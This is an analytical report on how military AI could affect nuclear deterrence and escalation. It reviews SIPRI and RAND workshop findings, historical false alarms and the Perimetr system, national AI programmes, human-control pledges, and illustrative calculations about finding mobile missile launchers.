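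A learning system is hard to use for verification because it needs a lot of reliable data, and nobody is sure what a good set of examples of secret nuclear activity would look like. Nobody can fully explain the system's conclusions either, so a government accused of cheating could dismiss them.

A bigger problem is that most of the list is written from the owner's point of view. An unmanned submarine that reassures one government is a new nuclear threat to its rival, and SIPRI also counts autonomous nuclear delivery among the destabilizing uses. Surveillance can likewise be stabilizing or destabilizing, because a state can use it to watch for an attack or to choose targets for one.

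### Four destabilizing uses

The synthesis identifies four developments that could undermine deterrence. One is remote sensing. Fleets of cheap autonomous craft might find and follow missile submarines, though naval experts were extremely sceptical about tracking submarines in the open ocean.

AI could also make conventional weapons more dangerous to nuclear forces. It could guide missiles past air defences, fly stealthy drones, steer hypersonic vehicles, and help hackers disable an enemy's missiles before launch. According to Boulanin and colleagues, Chinese and Russian experts were particularly concerned about this. A fast, precise non-nuclear attack on a command network could leave a government unable to retaliate.

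Better missile defence and area denial (keeping an enemy's ships and aircraft out of a region) could also push a rival towards nuclear weapons. If its conventional forces can no longer get through, it may turn to low-yield nuclear weapons on delivery systems that are harder to stop and harder to control. SIPRI's evidence for this is thin. It cites the low-yield warheads that the United States put on submarines in response to Russia's supposed plan to "escalate to de-escalate", and the underwater drones and hypersonic vehicles that Russia and China are thought to want because of American missile defence and precise conventional weapons. These are reactions to older military problems, and AI plays at most a small part in them.

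The fourth development is the autonomous delivery of nuclear weapons. An armed drone that has lost contact with its commanders may be impossible to recall, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. Euro-Atlantic experts agreed that Western governments would not seriously consider such a weapon. Experts did not think North Korea could change the nuclear balance by building one, but they worried about an accident.

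### Fear before deployment

A technology that reassures the state that owns it can alarm other states, a problem the political scientist John Herz called a security dilemma in 1951. Boulanin and colleagues think AI makes this dilemma harder to manage because foreign governments cannot judge the quality of software as easily as they can count missiles. AI can also improve many different weapons, so these governments do not know which ones to worry about.

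Suppose a state has 50 mobile missiles and expects ten to survive a surprise attack. A stronger rival announces heavy spending on machine learning to search satellite images. The rival has deployed nothing, and its software may never work. But new missiles take years to build, so the weaker state's planners have to decide before they know whether it will. They assume that in ten years only two of the 50 would survive.

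At that rate, the state would need 250 missiles to have ten left after an attack. If it cannot afford them, it can adopt a policy of launch under attack, which is cheap and quick but leaves little time to check a warning. The rival then sees either a fivefold build-up or missiles on high alert, and has a good reason to spend even more on finding them. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

The synthesis lists five ways a frightened state might react. It could enlarge its arsenal, raise its alert level, adopt a more aggressive nuclear doctrine, automate its launch procedures, or join the race for military AI and lower its safety standards to catch up.

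The closest real case in the synthesis is Russia's response to the Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 American plan to keep the US lead in conventional forces through new technology. Russians openly discussed answering it with more nuclear weapons, as the United States had relied on tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s to offset the larger Soviet army. They were reacting to a plan, which fits the argument. But the plan covered much more than AI, and Russia had other reasons to rely on nuclear weapons, so the case doesn't show how much AI contributed.

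The discussion of China was more hypothetical. Several workshop participants thought that American improvements in accuracy and missile defence could lead states to abandon no-first-use pledges. One expert at the Beijing workshop said that these improvements had not yet had a major effect on China's policy, but argued that they might if AI made a first strike so effective that China's second strike became a "third strike", too late to count as retaliation.

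Participants also saw limits to the security dilemma, doubting that fear of AI would make a state raise its alert level unless relations were already deteriorating dramatically. They thought the major nuclear powers were very unlikely to automate launch completely, although no treaty forbids it. States have not settled the issue since. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that states generally agree on human control over nuclear decisions but have not agreed on how to define it.

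Concern about retaliatory forces has also persisted. Sethi (2026), in a policy brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, describes four ways AI could harm nuclear deterrence and puts the threat to the survival of second-strike forces first.

### How a crisis might turn nuclear

Workshop participants also discussed several ways AI might turn a crisis or a conventional war nuclear. Boulanin and colleagues classify these as accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation.

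The main accidental scenario is a modern version of the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when the officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles made no sense. In the modern version, a machine-learning system reports the attack and leaders have minutes to respond. Some participants expected automation bias to increase the danger, since people would check a system less if they knew it was better than the old one. A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert would not launch on a warning from a single system. In future, these states would probably combine several systems with different algorithms and training data.

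This works well against one faulty sensor. It works less well for machine learning, because separate systems might all learn from similar simulations and make the same mistake. Other participants doubted that an insecure state would pay for so many safeguards, though they did not think a false alarm was likely in India, Pakistan or North Korea outside a deep crisis or war.

Human supervision has its own weaknesses. Operators can lose track of what an automated system is doing and fail to take over in time. SIPRI blames this for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot missile batteries hit friendly forces. Operators may also be unable to tell whether a strange warning comes from a malfunction or an enemy trick. One expert therefore wanted different people to run early warning and authorize launches.

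In the inadvertent scenarios, one side misunderstands the purpose of an unmanned craft. It might take a surveillance drone for an armed one, or assume that a conventionally armed drone carries a nuclear weapon. Participants did not think either mistake would be enough to cause a nuclear war in the near term, and their reasons differed by region:

- **India and Pakistan** were only beginning to adopt armed drones. They had also bombed each other's territory in February 2019, reportedly without changing the alert status of their nuclear weapons.
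- **China and the United States** had already had an incident of this kind. China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it within about a week, with little damage to relations. A manned submarine would have been a far more serious matter. A Chinese expert was more worried about cyberattacks.
- **Russia and the United States** were the most worrying pair, because they kept nuclear weapons on alert, their relations were very bad, and it is difficult to identify anything under water.

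The synthesis also relies on China's no-first-use pledge to keep a misunderstanding with the United States or India from going nuclear. This is in tension with its earlier warning that AI might lead China to give up the pledge.

One participant devised a scenario for the Russian case. Sensors near the naval base at Murmansk detect an unknown object that might be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert, the United States notices and does the same, and each side has evidence that the other is preparing for war. The object is actually a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear American ally, which lost control of it and failed to tell Washington. AI plays a small part in this scenario. The escalation comes mostly from the two alerts, which the ally could have prevented with a phone call.

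A third party might also create a crisis on purpose. In one example, fake videos convince Americans that chemical weapons have killed US soldiers in Syria, and other fakes suggest that the United States has put its nuclear forces on high alert. Workshop participants thought this was possible but would take a lot of skill, data and publicity. Convincing fakes are much easier to make now than they were in 2020, so the need for technical skill offers less protection. Indian and Pakistani participants said that only one government has to believe the fake.

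Participants found it hard to believe that a state would deliberately escalate by striking first because a machine-learning system had predicted an enemy attack from intelligence data. The system would lack real data, its designers would build in their own assumptions about the enemy, and leaders would look for confirmation elsewhere before starting a nuclear war. Participants found it more plausible that a state losing a conventional war, partly because of its enemy's AI, would use nuclear weapons to make up for its weakness, though AI would be only one of the reasons it was losing.

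Boulanin and colleagues concluded that AI alone was unlikely to be the decisive trigger for nuclear use. They thought political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. Their scenarios support this well, since in nearly all of them AI makes much difference only when there is already a serious crisis, a war or very hostile relations. The conclusion is fairly modest, though, because hardly any technology could start a nuclear war by itself. AI might still make the difference in an already dangerous crisis, and the workshops produced no estimate of how likely that was.

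### What SIPRI kept and changed in 2025

In June 2025 SIPRI published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a short paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. They kept much of the 2020 argument, including the danger of entanglement, the importance of perceptions and the idea that weaker nuclear powers have more to fear. But they concentrated on AI outside nuclear weapon systems, especially decision-support systems and autonomy in conventional weapons that could attack nuclear forces.

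Machine advice is much more prominent than it was in 2020. Chernavskikh and Palayer divide decision-support systems into those that describe a situation, those that predict what will happen and those that recommend what to do. Even a purely descriptive system can encourage escalation, because the wording and choice of facts in a summary of enemy troop movements can make an attack seem imminent. Predictive systems are more reliable for physical events, such as where a missile will land, than for an enemy's intentions. People may also easily overestimate what the language models that have appeared since 2020 can do, because they can talk to them in ordinary language.

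The paper also gives a better account of why countries differ, because it compares specific national arrangements instead of regions. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, so bad advice is more dangerous there than in China or India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. Researchers can check these facts about individual governments, which makes them more useful than a general claim about East Asia or Europe.

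Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied nuclear arsenals to remain fairly secure against conventional attack in the near term, but smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. They think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worries about advanced American conventional weapons. Their argument is close to the 2020 one about asymmetry, but they identify more clearly who is at risk.

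The evidence later improved a little. In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues expected the latest advances to take "many years, if not decades" to become military capabilities. By 2025 Ukraine had used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 listed drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. The doctrine is stronger evidence of Russia's position than a workshop remark, but it is also meant to deter, and it covers drones whether or not they use AI.

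The 2025 paper has no equivalent of the five stabilizing uses. It mentions benefits such as better situational awareness and faster decisions, but treats them mainly as reasons armed forces want AI. Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether AI creates new nuclear risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation. They leave the question open, whereas several contributors to the Euro-Atlantic volume were fairly confident in 2019 that AI mostly made familiar risks worse.

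## What nuclear-armed states had automated and what they were building

Nuclear-armed states automated parts of their forces long before deep learning, so history and published documents offer a partial check on the opinions about AI's possible effects gathered at the RAND and SIPRI workshops. Boulanin and colleagues reviewed that history in 2020 and then surveyed what eight of these states were doing with AI.

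### False alarms

The United States and the Soviet Union saw a use for automation in nuclear forces as early as the 1960s. Both wanted to be able to retaliate on warning of an attack, so they needed radar and satellite data to reach their leaders within minutes. They also used computers for targeting missiles, planning the refuelling of bombers and sending launch orders. The sensors and chips of the time were poor, and both sides had many false alarms. Boulanin and colleagues describe three:

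| Date | What the machines reported | What people did | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet strike, shown at three American command posts | Senior officers conferred, checked the raw satellite and radar data and cancelled the alert. Meanwhile the missile force received a preliminary warning and all of North America's interceptors went on alert | A simulated attack had got into the live warning display |
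| 3 June 1980 | A Soviet strike, with a number of missiles that kept changing | Officers conferred and found no attack in the raw data, while missile and bomber crews went on alert | One computer chip had failed |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Stanislav Petrov's team could neither confirm nor rule out an attack. He reported a false alarm | A satellite had made a false identification |

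They infer that errors like these could have led to the use of nuclear weapons if people had not intervened. Both governments knew the machines' limits and kept humans in charge of checking warnings and ordering a launch.

The American cases mainly support having independent sources of data. The officers could check the warnings against sensors that the fault had not affected, and a computer could have made the same comparison. Human judgement mattered more in Petrov's case. He knew the warning system's weaknesses, and he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. A programmer could have written a rule about small attacks, but only if someone had thought of it in advance.

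None of these systems used machine learning, so their failures are only an analogy for how it might fail. A neural network that combined many sensors into one assessment might well be more accurate than the Soviet satellites. But it would also make it harder for officers to check sensors against each other, as they did in 1979, unless they could still see the separate readings.

Averted disasters are also hard to learn from. No false alarm has ever caused a nuclear war, so somebody caught every serious one on record. Even if people had only a 50 per cent chance of catching each alarm, they would catch three in a row one time in eight. A failure might have destroyed the archives and killed the historians, leaving only successes to study.

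The sample is also biased in the other direction, because routine corrections, unlike dramatic incidents, don't get into books. If Petrov incidents happen all the time, as a Russian expert said at one of the regional workshops, people have caught far more false alarms than the famous cases suggest.

The record also contains no real attacks. Petrov's scepticism was correct in 1983, but nobody knows how often the same attitude would lead an officer to dismiss a real strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists fewer missed attacks as a possible benefit of AI in early warning, and Boulanin and colleagues found that Chinese military writers worried about failing to see an attack coming. The three cases show that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens or whether AI would make it more or less frequent.

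### Perimetr and the American planning experiment

Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, was meant for a real attack that killed the Soviet leadership before it could respond. The Soviet Union deployed it in 1985. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the system checked three things:

1. Had someone switched it on?
2. Had a nuclear weapon hit Soviet soil?
3. Had it lost contact with the General Staff's war room?

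If contact remained, someone with authority was presumably still alive, and the system did nothing. If all three conditions held, it transferred launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

In this account, from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, people still made the final decision. But the country table in the same SIPRI report describes Perimetr as launching a nuclear strike automatically based on sensor data. The difference matters because a crew can refuse to fire, though one that had detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with Moscow might not hesitate for long.

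Perimetr also complicates the case against automatic retaliation. It was reportedly intended to give Soviet leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning in a crisis, because they could be sure that retaliation would follow even if they were killed. The system may have reassured them, but it could hardly deter Americans, because the Soviet Union kept it secret until the end of the Cold War.

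The United States built no equivalent of Perimetr because it feared that a malfunction could cause a nuclear catastrophe. But it did develop rockets similar to Perimetr's, which could broadcast pre-recorded launch orders if normal communications failed.

Geist and Lohn's main American example is the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment of the 1980s, which applied the AI of the time to the problem of Soviet mobile missiles. The software was supposed to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for B-2 bomber crews to carry out. Because people would have kept control of the weapons, the project fits Geist and Lohn's argument that AI can threaten an enemy's retaliatory forces without controlling a launcher. It is much stronger evidence of what the United States wanted to do than of the software's ability to find enough missiles to matter.

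In August 2019 two American experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, called on the United States to develop an AI-based system for automatic retaliation. Boulanin and colleagues found that nuclear-weapon experts generally agreed that machine learning should stay out of nuclear command and control, even if it became technically possible to use it there. They treat Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as a notable exception.

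### Do insecure states automate first?

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that states that doubt their ability to retaliate have the most reason to automate. Such states may accept the risks of brittle software and automation bias to keep their deterrent. Horowitz had made a similar argument about autonomous nuclear weapons in his SIPRI essay.

The paper also suggests two motives that have less to do with survival. A government might threaten to automate its launch procedures to coerce a rival, an idea researchers have since tested in experiments. Or it might fear a coup and automate its forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Better relations with foreign rivals would do little to remove the second motive.

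Horowitz and colleagues think that automation, used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable, prevent accidents and give leaders more time. They distinguish machine learning from older systems that follow rules written by experts. Armed forces have used rule-based systems in nuclear operations for decades, and these work well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones. Horowitz and colleagues consider machine learning too immature and too easy to deceive to run high-risk tasks without human control, so they expect cautious government bureaucracies to adopt it late.

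Perimetr fits the argument about insecurity well. The Soviet Union feared an attack on its leaders and built Perimetr to retaliate without them. The United States decided that the risk of such a system malfunctioning was too great.

Insecurity explains automation less well in other countries. China had a small and vulnerable arsenal for decades, but the SIPRI table on China lists no equivalent of Perimetr. North Korea has at least as much reason to fear a disarming attack, yet Boulanin and colleagues found no public evidence that it had applied machine learning or autonomy to its nuclear forces. It may lack the means, or it may be hiding the work. A vulnerable state can also hide its missiles or build more instead of automating. Insecurity may therefore motivate automation, but it doesn't reliably predict it, and one Soviet system is not enough to establish a general pattern.

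### Counting autonomous systems

In 2017 SIPRI published a broader survey of autonomy in military systems, intended mainly for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Its researchers chose 12 countries from among the largest arms producers. The researchers included both weapons and unarmed robots that could do at least one of five things by themselves: move, deal with targets, process intelligence, cooperate with other systems or people, or look after their own condition.

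The information came from industry guides, company websites, newspapers, interviews, scientific articles and YouTube videos. The researchers tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, but many were hard to verify, so they colour-coded the entries by reliability.

By April 2017 the dataset contained 381 systems:

| Category | Count |
|---|---|
| Armed status | 175 armed, 195 unarmed, 11 unclear |
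| Where they operate | 221 in the air, 90 on land, 68 at sea, 2 in more than one domain |
| Development | 225 completed, 131 under way, 11 cancelled, 14 unknown |

Autonomy was most often used for movement. Some 277 systems could direct their own motion in some way, but most of those advertised as navigating autonomously only followed coordinates that a person had entered. Targeting was another common use, and SIPRI found 154 systems that used autonomy for at least part of the process of identifying, tracking, selecting or attacking a target.

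The targeting software was fairly crude. It compared sensor data with a library of stored signatures, a method that dates from the 1970s. It could usually recognise only large, well-defined military objects such as tanks and aircraft, and it made many more mistakes in bad weather or against a cluttered background. Machine learning in weapons was still experimental.

Most weapons that could find and attack targets without human involvement were defensive. They included guns and missiles that shoot down incoming missiles when people would react too slowly. At least 89 countries had automatic air defences. The only offensive type known to select and attack targets by itself was the loitering weapon, which flies over an area until it finds a target.

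This old software was quite different from the machine-learning systems discussed at the workshops, but it was already in service around the world and could also cause an incident if it misidentified an aircraft during a crisis.

The dataset provides little direct evidence about nuclear risk because it does not classify systems by nuclear role. It excludes Pakistan and North Korea, and it leaves out cruise missiles and torpedoes because collecting data on them would have required a separate study. It counts types of system, not units, so a prototype counts the same as a weapon a country has bought by the thousand.

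### The American, Russian and Chinese tables

The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues covers nuclear forces more directly. It has a table for each of the eight declared nuclear-armed states, a group that excludes Israel. Each table gives examples of AI in early warning and surveillance, command and control, weapon delivery and missile defence, and other activities such as cyber operations.

The examples for the three largest powers break down as follows:

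| Country | Deployed | In production | In research and development | Examples where AI use was absent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Russia | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 of 8 |
| China | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 of 10 |

Russia leads in these counts, but the report describes the United States as the most advanced country in military AI and Russia as unlikely to be able to compete at the same level as either the United States or China. The counts depend heavily on what each country chooses to publish and on what the researchers treated as an example of AI.

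**United States.** The only deployed example is the Aegis missile-defence system, and the only one in production is Orca, a very large unmanned submarine. The rest is research, and much of it has no specific nuclear purpose:

- Project Maven analysed surveillance video from counterinsurgency operations.
- Perdix was a swarm of small drones that could carry out surveillance together.
- Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship, was designed to detect and trail submarines. This makes it more relevant to nuclear deterrence than most of the list.

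The table includes three hypersonic weapons, because machine learning might help to guide them, and a 2016 cybersecurity competition. Under command and control, it lists Deep Green, a project to help commanders generate and compare plans, and reported research on managing the nuclear stockpile. None of this shows AI being used to authorise or transmit a launch order. Boulanin and colleagues thought machine learning would probably play a part in modernising the American arsenal, but found no public information on how large a part.

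**Russia.** Perimetr is the only deployed example in nuclear command and control, and its rules, described above, are simple enough that many people would not call them AI. The other deployed examples are an information system at the National Defence Operations Centre, aircraft equipment that detects submarines and other targets, on-board guidance for hypersonic cruise missiles, and an armed ground robot called Nerekhta. Under research and development, the table lists an early-warning radar, the Poseidon underwater drone and the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile, which can change course to avoid missile defences.

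Russian claims are particularly hard to check. When Russia presented an upgraded Tu-22M3M bomber in 2018, the commander of its long-range aviation said that "this plane has artificial intelligence". The researchers could not establish whether this was true or what the AI was supposed to do.

**China.** The table marks the use of AI as absent or unclear for half the Chinese examples, including the GJ-11 stealth drone and the CJ-10 cruise missile, although the accompanying text lists both among the most indisputable cases. The evidence is somewhat better for the DF-ZF hypersonic glide vehicle, which reportedly uses AI, and for a large unmanned submarine that would need to navigate by itself.

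The most interesting Chinese entry is a command system for joint operations that was in production by 2020. Its designers based it on a study of Deep Green, which the American table still lists as research. This is fairly good evidence that states copy each other's published projects, but it isn't evidence that China intended to use the system for nuclear decisions.

Official ambitions went well beyond these projects. Vladimir Putin declared in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia's draft national strategy of October 2019 did not mention military uses of AI. The head of Sberbank, which helped to write the strategy, said Russia had no more than 6,500 AI researchers in 2017. By comparison, Amazon had more than 10,000 people working on its Alexa assistant alone. China had a more concrete plan for exploiting civilian research, with close links between universities, companies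 and the armed forces. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 mentioned autonomous systems only in a brief reference to Poseidon.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Boulanin and colleagues warn that states may exaggerate or conceal their progress, and the tables cannot correct for this. A blank entry may mean that a country has no such project, that the project is secret, or that no accessible source describes it. For North Korea, the researchers had to rely partly on university papers about detecting hackers and steering robots.

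The "AI in use" column is also misleading, because it marks projects still in development. The tables are therefore more useful as a list of publicly known interests than as a measure of what was in service. They can't support a ranking of countries, and a project's absence from them is especially poor evidence that it didn't exist.

The SIPRI report also argues for calling this competition a "capability race" rather than an "AI arms race", because AI is not a weapon and civilian companies lead most of the research. It warns that talk of an arms race could help bring one about.

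### Has adoption been slow and steady?

Boulanin and colleagues expected the adoption of AI in nuclear weapon systems to be "slow and steady". Nuclear forces are conservative about technology. In 2016 the American armed forces still used 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations. The Department of Defense explained that the system still worked, and the disks were reportedly replaced in 2019. The researchers also saw little need for machine learning in command and control, because more traditional software could automate more of it and was easier to understand.

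The forecast gives no dates or rates, so it is hard to prove wrong. The public record on NC3 since 2020 is mostly consistent with it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help process information for nuclear decision-makers but must never make the decision for them. This suggests a gradual move towards decision support. But outsiders see only what governments disclose, so rapid adoption in secret could look much the same.

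Poseidon, first known as Status-6, has also moved slowly. A Russian television report revealed the project in 2015. By 2020 the drone reportedly had a range of 10,000 kilometres and could dive to 1,000 metres, and Boulanin and colleagues expected it to be ready for the navy soon. In October 2025, Putin announced a test in which it ran on its nuclear power unit.

Poseidon matters more as a precedent for unmanned nuclear delivery than as an example of advanced AI. The SIPRI report notes that ballistic missiles also fly themselves once launched, but that unmanned craft could have an advantage because a government can send them on patrol and call them back. Poseidon would lack this advantage in deep water, where it would be out of radio contact. The United States has been more cautious. Its B-21 bomber was reportedly designed to fly with or without a crew, but in a planning document the Air Force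 doubted that unmanned aircraft would be considered for nuclear strikes.

The forecast of "slow and steady" adoption is less accurate outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The American table lists Project Maven as research on surveillance video. By 2026 its successor, the Maven Smart System, was using Claude in operations. Its intelligence work is not part of nuclear command, but SIPRI's broad definition of nuclear weapon systems covers intelligence, and by that definition adoption has been faster than forecast.

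### Pledges of human control

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The 2022 pledge is broader than the US–China statement because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision itself. A president who ordered a strike because of a mistaken AI warning would still have made the decision, so the US–China statement gives little protection against automation bias. But the pledge doesn't define how much a person must understand or check, a gap that Su and colleagues pointed out.

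Neither pledge is legally binding or has any means of verification. Boulanin and colleagues had expected verification to be difficult, because inspectors would have to examine a command system's code to confirm that it had no automatic mode, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that. They cited the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of a ban without a verification system.

The US–China statement also probably required neither government to give up anything it wanted. It is still useful as a public standard, because automating launch later would break a commitment both leaders made. Russia, which has the best-known automated retaliation system, took part in neither pledge.

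### SIPRI's four recommendations

Boulanin and colleagues recommended four kinds of measure, which states could take in any order or at the same time. States and researchers have acted on some of them more than others:

| Recommendation | Action by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Raise awareness and reach a realistic view of the risks | Substantial, mostly through research institutes and expert meetings, some with government support |
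| Be more open about military and nuclear uses of AI | Partial. Some states have published general policies and pledges, but little about how AI fits into nuclear modernization |
| Work together on AI safety and on uses that benefit everyone | Limited. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but there is little public sign of joint technical work on nuclear risks |
| Agree on concrete limits in nuclear forces | Partial. The pledges of human control address the launch decision, but there is no treaty |

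The paper had also proposed three safeguards: thorough testing of new AI systems, warning from more than one type of sensor, each using different recognition software, and checks by properly trained people. These would do more to prevent a repeat of the 1979 or 1983 false alarms than a general pledge would. Nuclear-armed states have not publicly agreed on a common standard for any of them.

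## Calculations about finding and destroying missiles and submarines

Fear for retaliatory forces, the first of the six mechanisms, depends on the technical claim that AI could help an enemy find hidden nuclear weapons and destroy them before they fire. The workshop participants could only debate this claim, but engineers can check part of it with calculations. The American and Israeli air forces also tested part of it in 2026, when they spent weeks hunting missile launchers in Iran.

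### Why states hide their missiles

Accurate warheads can destroy silos, so nuclear-armed states put some of their missiles on submarines, and several also put them on trucks or trains. Even a small hidden force can deter an attack, because an attacker who fears retaliation has to find nearly all of it.

Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an enemy has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the enemy has only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50 (0.95 to the power of 50), and an average of 2.5 launchers survive. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives. In practice the chances may not be independent. For example, an enemy relying on a stolen patrol schedule might find every launcher, or none if the schedule was fake.

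States that lose confidence in their hidden forces may turn to more dangerous alternatives. Russia had planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones, but then developed a new silo-based missile, Sarmat. Geist and Lohn attribute this to Russian fears for the mobile launchers. An undefended silo would probably not survive an attack, so Russia planned a defence system to make incoming warheads explode slightly too far away to destroy it. Geist and Lohn think Sarmat also commits Russia, in effect, to launching under attack.

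Horowitz (2026) still holds, tentatively, that states less sure of their ability to retaliate are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

### RAND's launcher model

Geist and Lohn's main calculation comes from unpublished research by their RAND colleagues Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, who modelled an attack on a mobile launcher. The model accounted for the limits of sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapons and the distance at which each weapon would destroy its target.

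The results depend mainly on how long the weapon flies after the attacker's last update on the launcher's position, and on the weapon's radius of effect, which ranges from almost nothing to 5 kilometres.

| Weapon | Launched from | Number needed per launcher |
|---|---|---|
| W88 warhead, 475 kilotons | Submarine, ten minutes' flight away | 3 |
| W76 warhead, 100 kilotons | Submarine, ten minutes' flight away | 5 |
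| Nuclear cruise missile, 30 or 200 kilotons | Close to the target | 1 or 2 |
| Conventional weapons | A few minutes' flight away or less | No single figure, but possibly a practical option |

At these rates, an attack on 50 launchers would take 150 of the larger submarine warheads or 250 of the smaller ones, even if the attacker knew where every launcher was when it fired.

An attack with the cruise missiles would take far fewer weapons, but the attacker has to bring them close. Geist and Lohn think this would be dangerous in itself. The opportunity to strike would last only minutes, so the attacker would be under pressure to take it. The other side would see the weapons gathering near its borders and might decide to use its missiles before it lost them. Conventional weapons could increase the danger, since a threat to use them is easier to believe than a nuclear threat.

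They suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance from each other's mobile missiles. This would be easier to verify than a limit on AI, because inspectors would look for ships, aircraft and launchers instead of examining code. But it would work poorly for cruise missiles on submarines, because navies keep their submarines' positions secret.

Nobody outside RAND can check the model, because Geist and Lohn don't give the launcher's speed, the roads available to it or the probability they mean by "high assurance". Their figures are useful for comparing weapons, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular attack would succeed.

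### A worked example

Simple geometry shows why time matters so much. The following example is an illustration and not RAND's method.

A launcher moves at 30 kilometres an hour. Ten minutes after the last sighting, it may be anywhere within 5 kilometres of that spot. To be sure of destroying it, the attacker must cover the whole circle with smaller discs, each of which represents the area in which one weapon would destroy the launcher. Three discs with a radius of 4.5 kilometres are enough, or five with a radius of 3.1 kilometres. (These match RAND's numbers for the two submarine warheads only because the example uses radii that produce them.)

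| Time since last sighting | Radius of the circle | 4.5 km discs needed | 3.1 km discs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 km | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 5 km | 3 | 5 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 km | 6 | 10 |
| 30 minutes | 15 km | At least 12 | At least 24 |

If the attacker halves the delay, the radius of the area the launcher could have reached also halves, and the area falls to a quarter. The launcher's crew can cancel this reduction by driving twice as fast.

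Real launchers mostly keep to roads, so the search area may be smaller than the circle. But the crew may park under a bridge or in a tunnel, which the example ignores.

### Why faster analysis is not enough

The delay includes the time needed to interpret the sensor data, decide to attack and send the order, as well as the weapon's flight. AI mostly shortens the time needed to interpret the data.

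Suppose image analysis takes five minutes and the weapon flies for ten, with no other delays. The attacker needs six of the larger weapons. Software that interprets the image instantly reduces that to three, after which only a shorter flight would save more time. If the weapon is only two minutes away, the same software reduces the number of smaller weapons needed from three to one. Faster analysis is therefore most useful to an attacker with weapons close by.

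The main exception is a weapon that can receive a new target position in flight. RAND's chart shows the Minuteman III, an American land-based missile, with and without such an update. Each update leaves the launcher less time to move away from its last known position, so a distant weapon could become effective if the attacker tracked the launcher throughout and the weapon could still change course. AI would matter much more here, because it would have to follow one vehicle among many without losing it. Geist and Lohn thought the number of weapons required would fall substantially only if they had extremely sophisticated guidance in the last part of their flight.

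### Decoys and false alarms

These calculations assume that the attacker has already identified a launcher correctly, which is generous to the attacker because launchers are rare and other large vehicles are common.

Suppose an area contains 50 launchers and 20,000 similar-looking trucks. A program recognises 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the trucks for launchers. It reports about 48 real launchers and 200 trucks, so four-fifths of its reports are wrong. Firing three warheads at every reported target would take more than 740 warheads. A stricter program would report fewer trucks but miss more launchers. Human analysts could check each report, but the launchers would keep moving while they did so.

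The defender can deliberately make the attacker's task harder by using decoys. A hundred convincing decoys could force the attacker to use up to 300 more warheads, and might cost far less than those warheads. Better sensors can expose crude decoys, for example by showing that they have no warm engine. But the defender can test its decoys against its own sensors and improve them before the attacker sees them.

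### Hunting launchers in Iran

In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". The wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026 came around the end of that period. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it has many missiles on mobile launchers.

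During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed more than half of Iran's missile launchers. In 2026 the United States and Israel carried out a much longer campaign. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that on 12 March Israeli officials claimed to have destroyed roughly two-thirds of the launchers. That figure had hardly changed after a week of intensive strikes, even though Iran had reportedly lost 80 per cent of its air defences.

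American intelligence assessments were less favourable to the attackers. Rediff's *US intel report counters Trump on Iran's missile capability* (2026) says that by early April the two countries had hit more than 12,300 targets, but Iran still had nearly half its launchers. Kogan (2026), in *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*, cites CNN as saying that this estimate included launchers that strikes had buried but not destroyed. In May, Israel National News' *Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026) reported an American assessment that Iran had about 75 per cent of its pre-war mobile launchers. The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*, citing the New York Times, put the figure at about 70 per cent.

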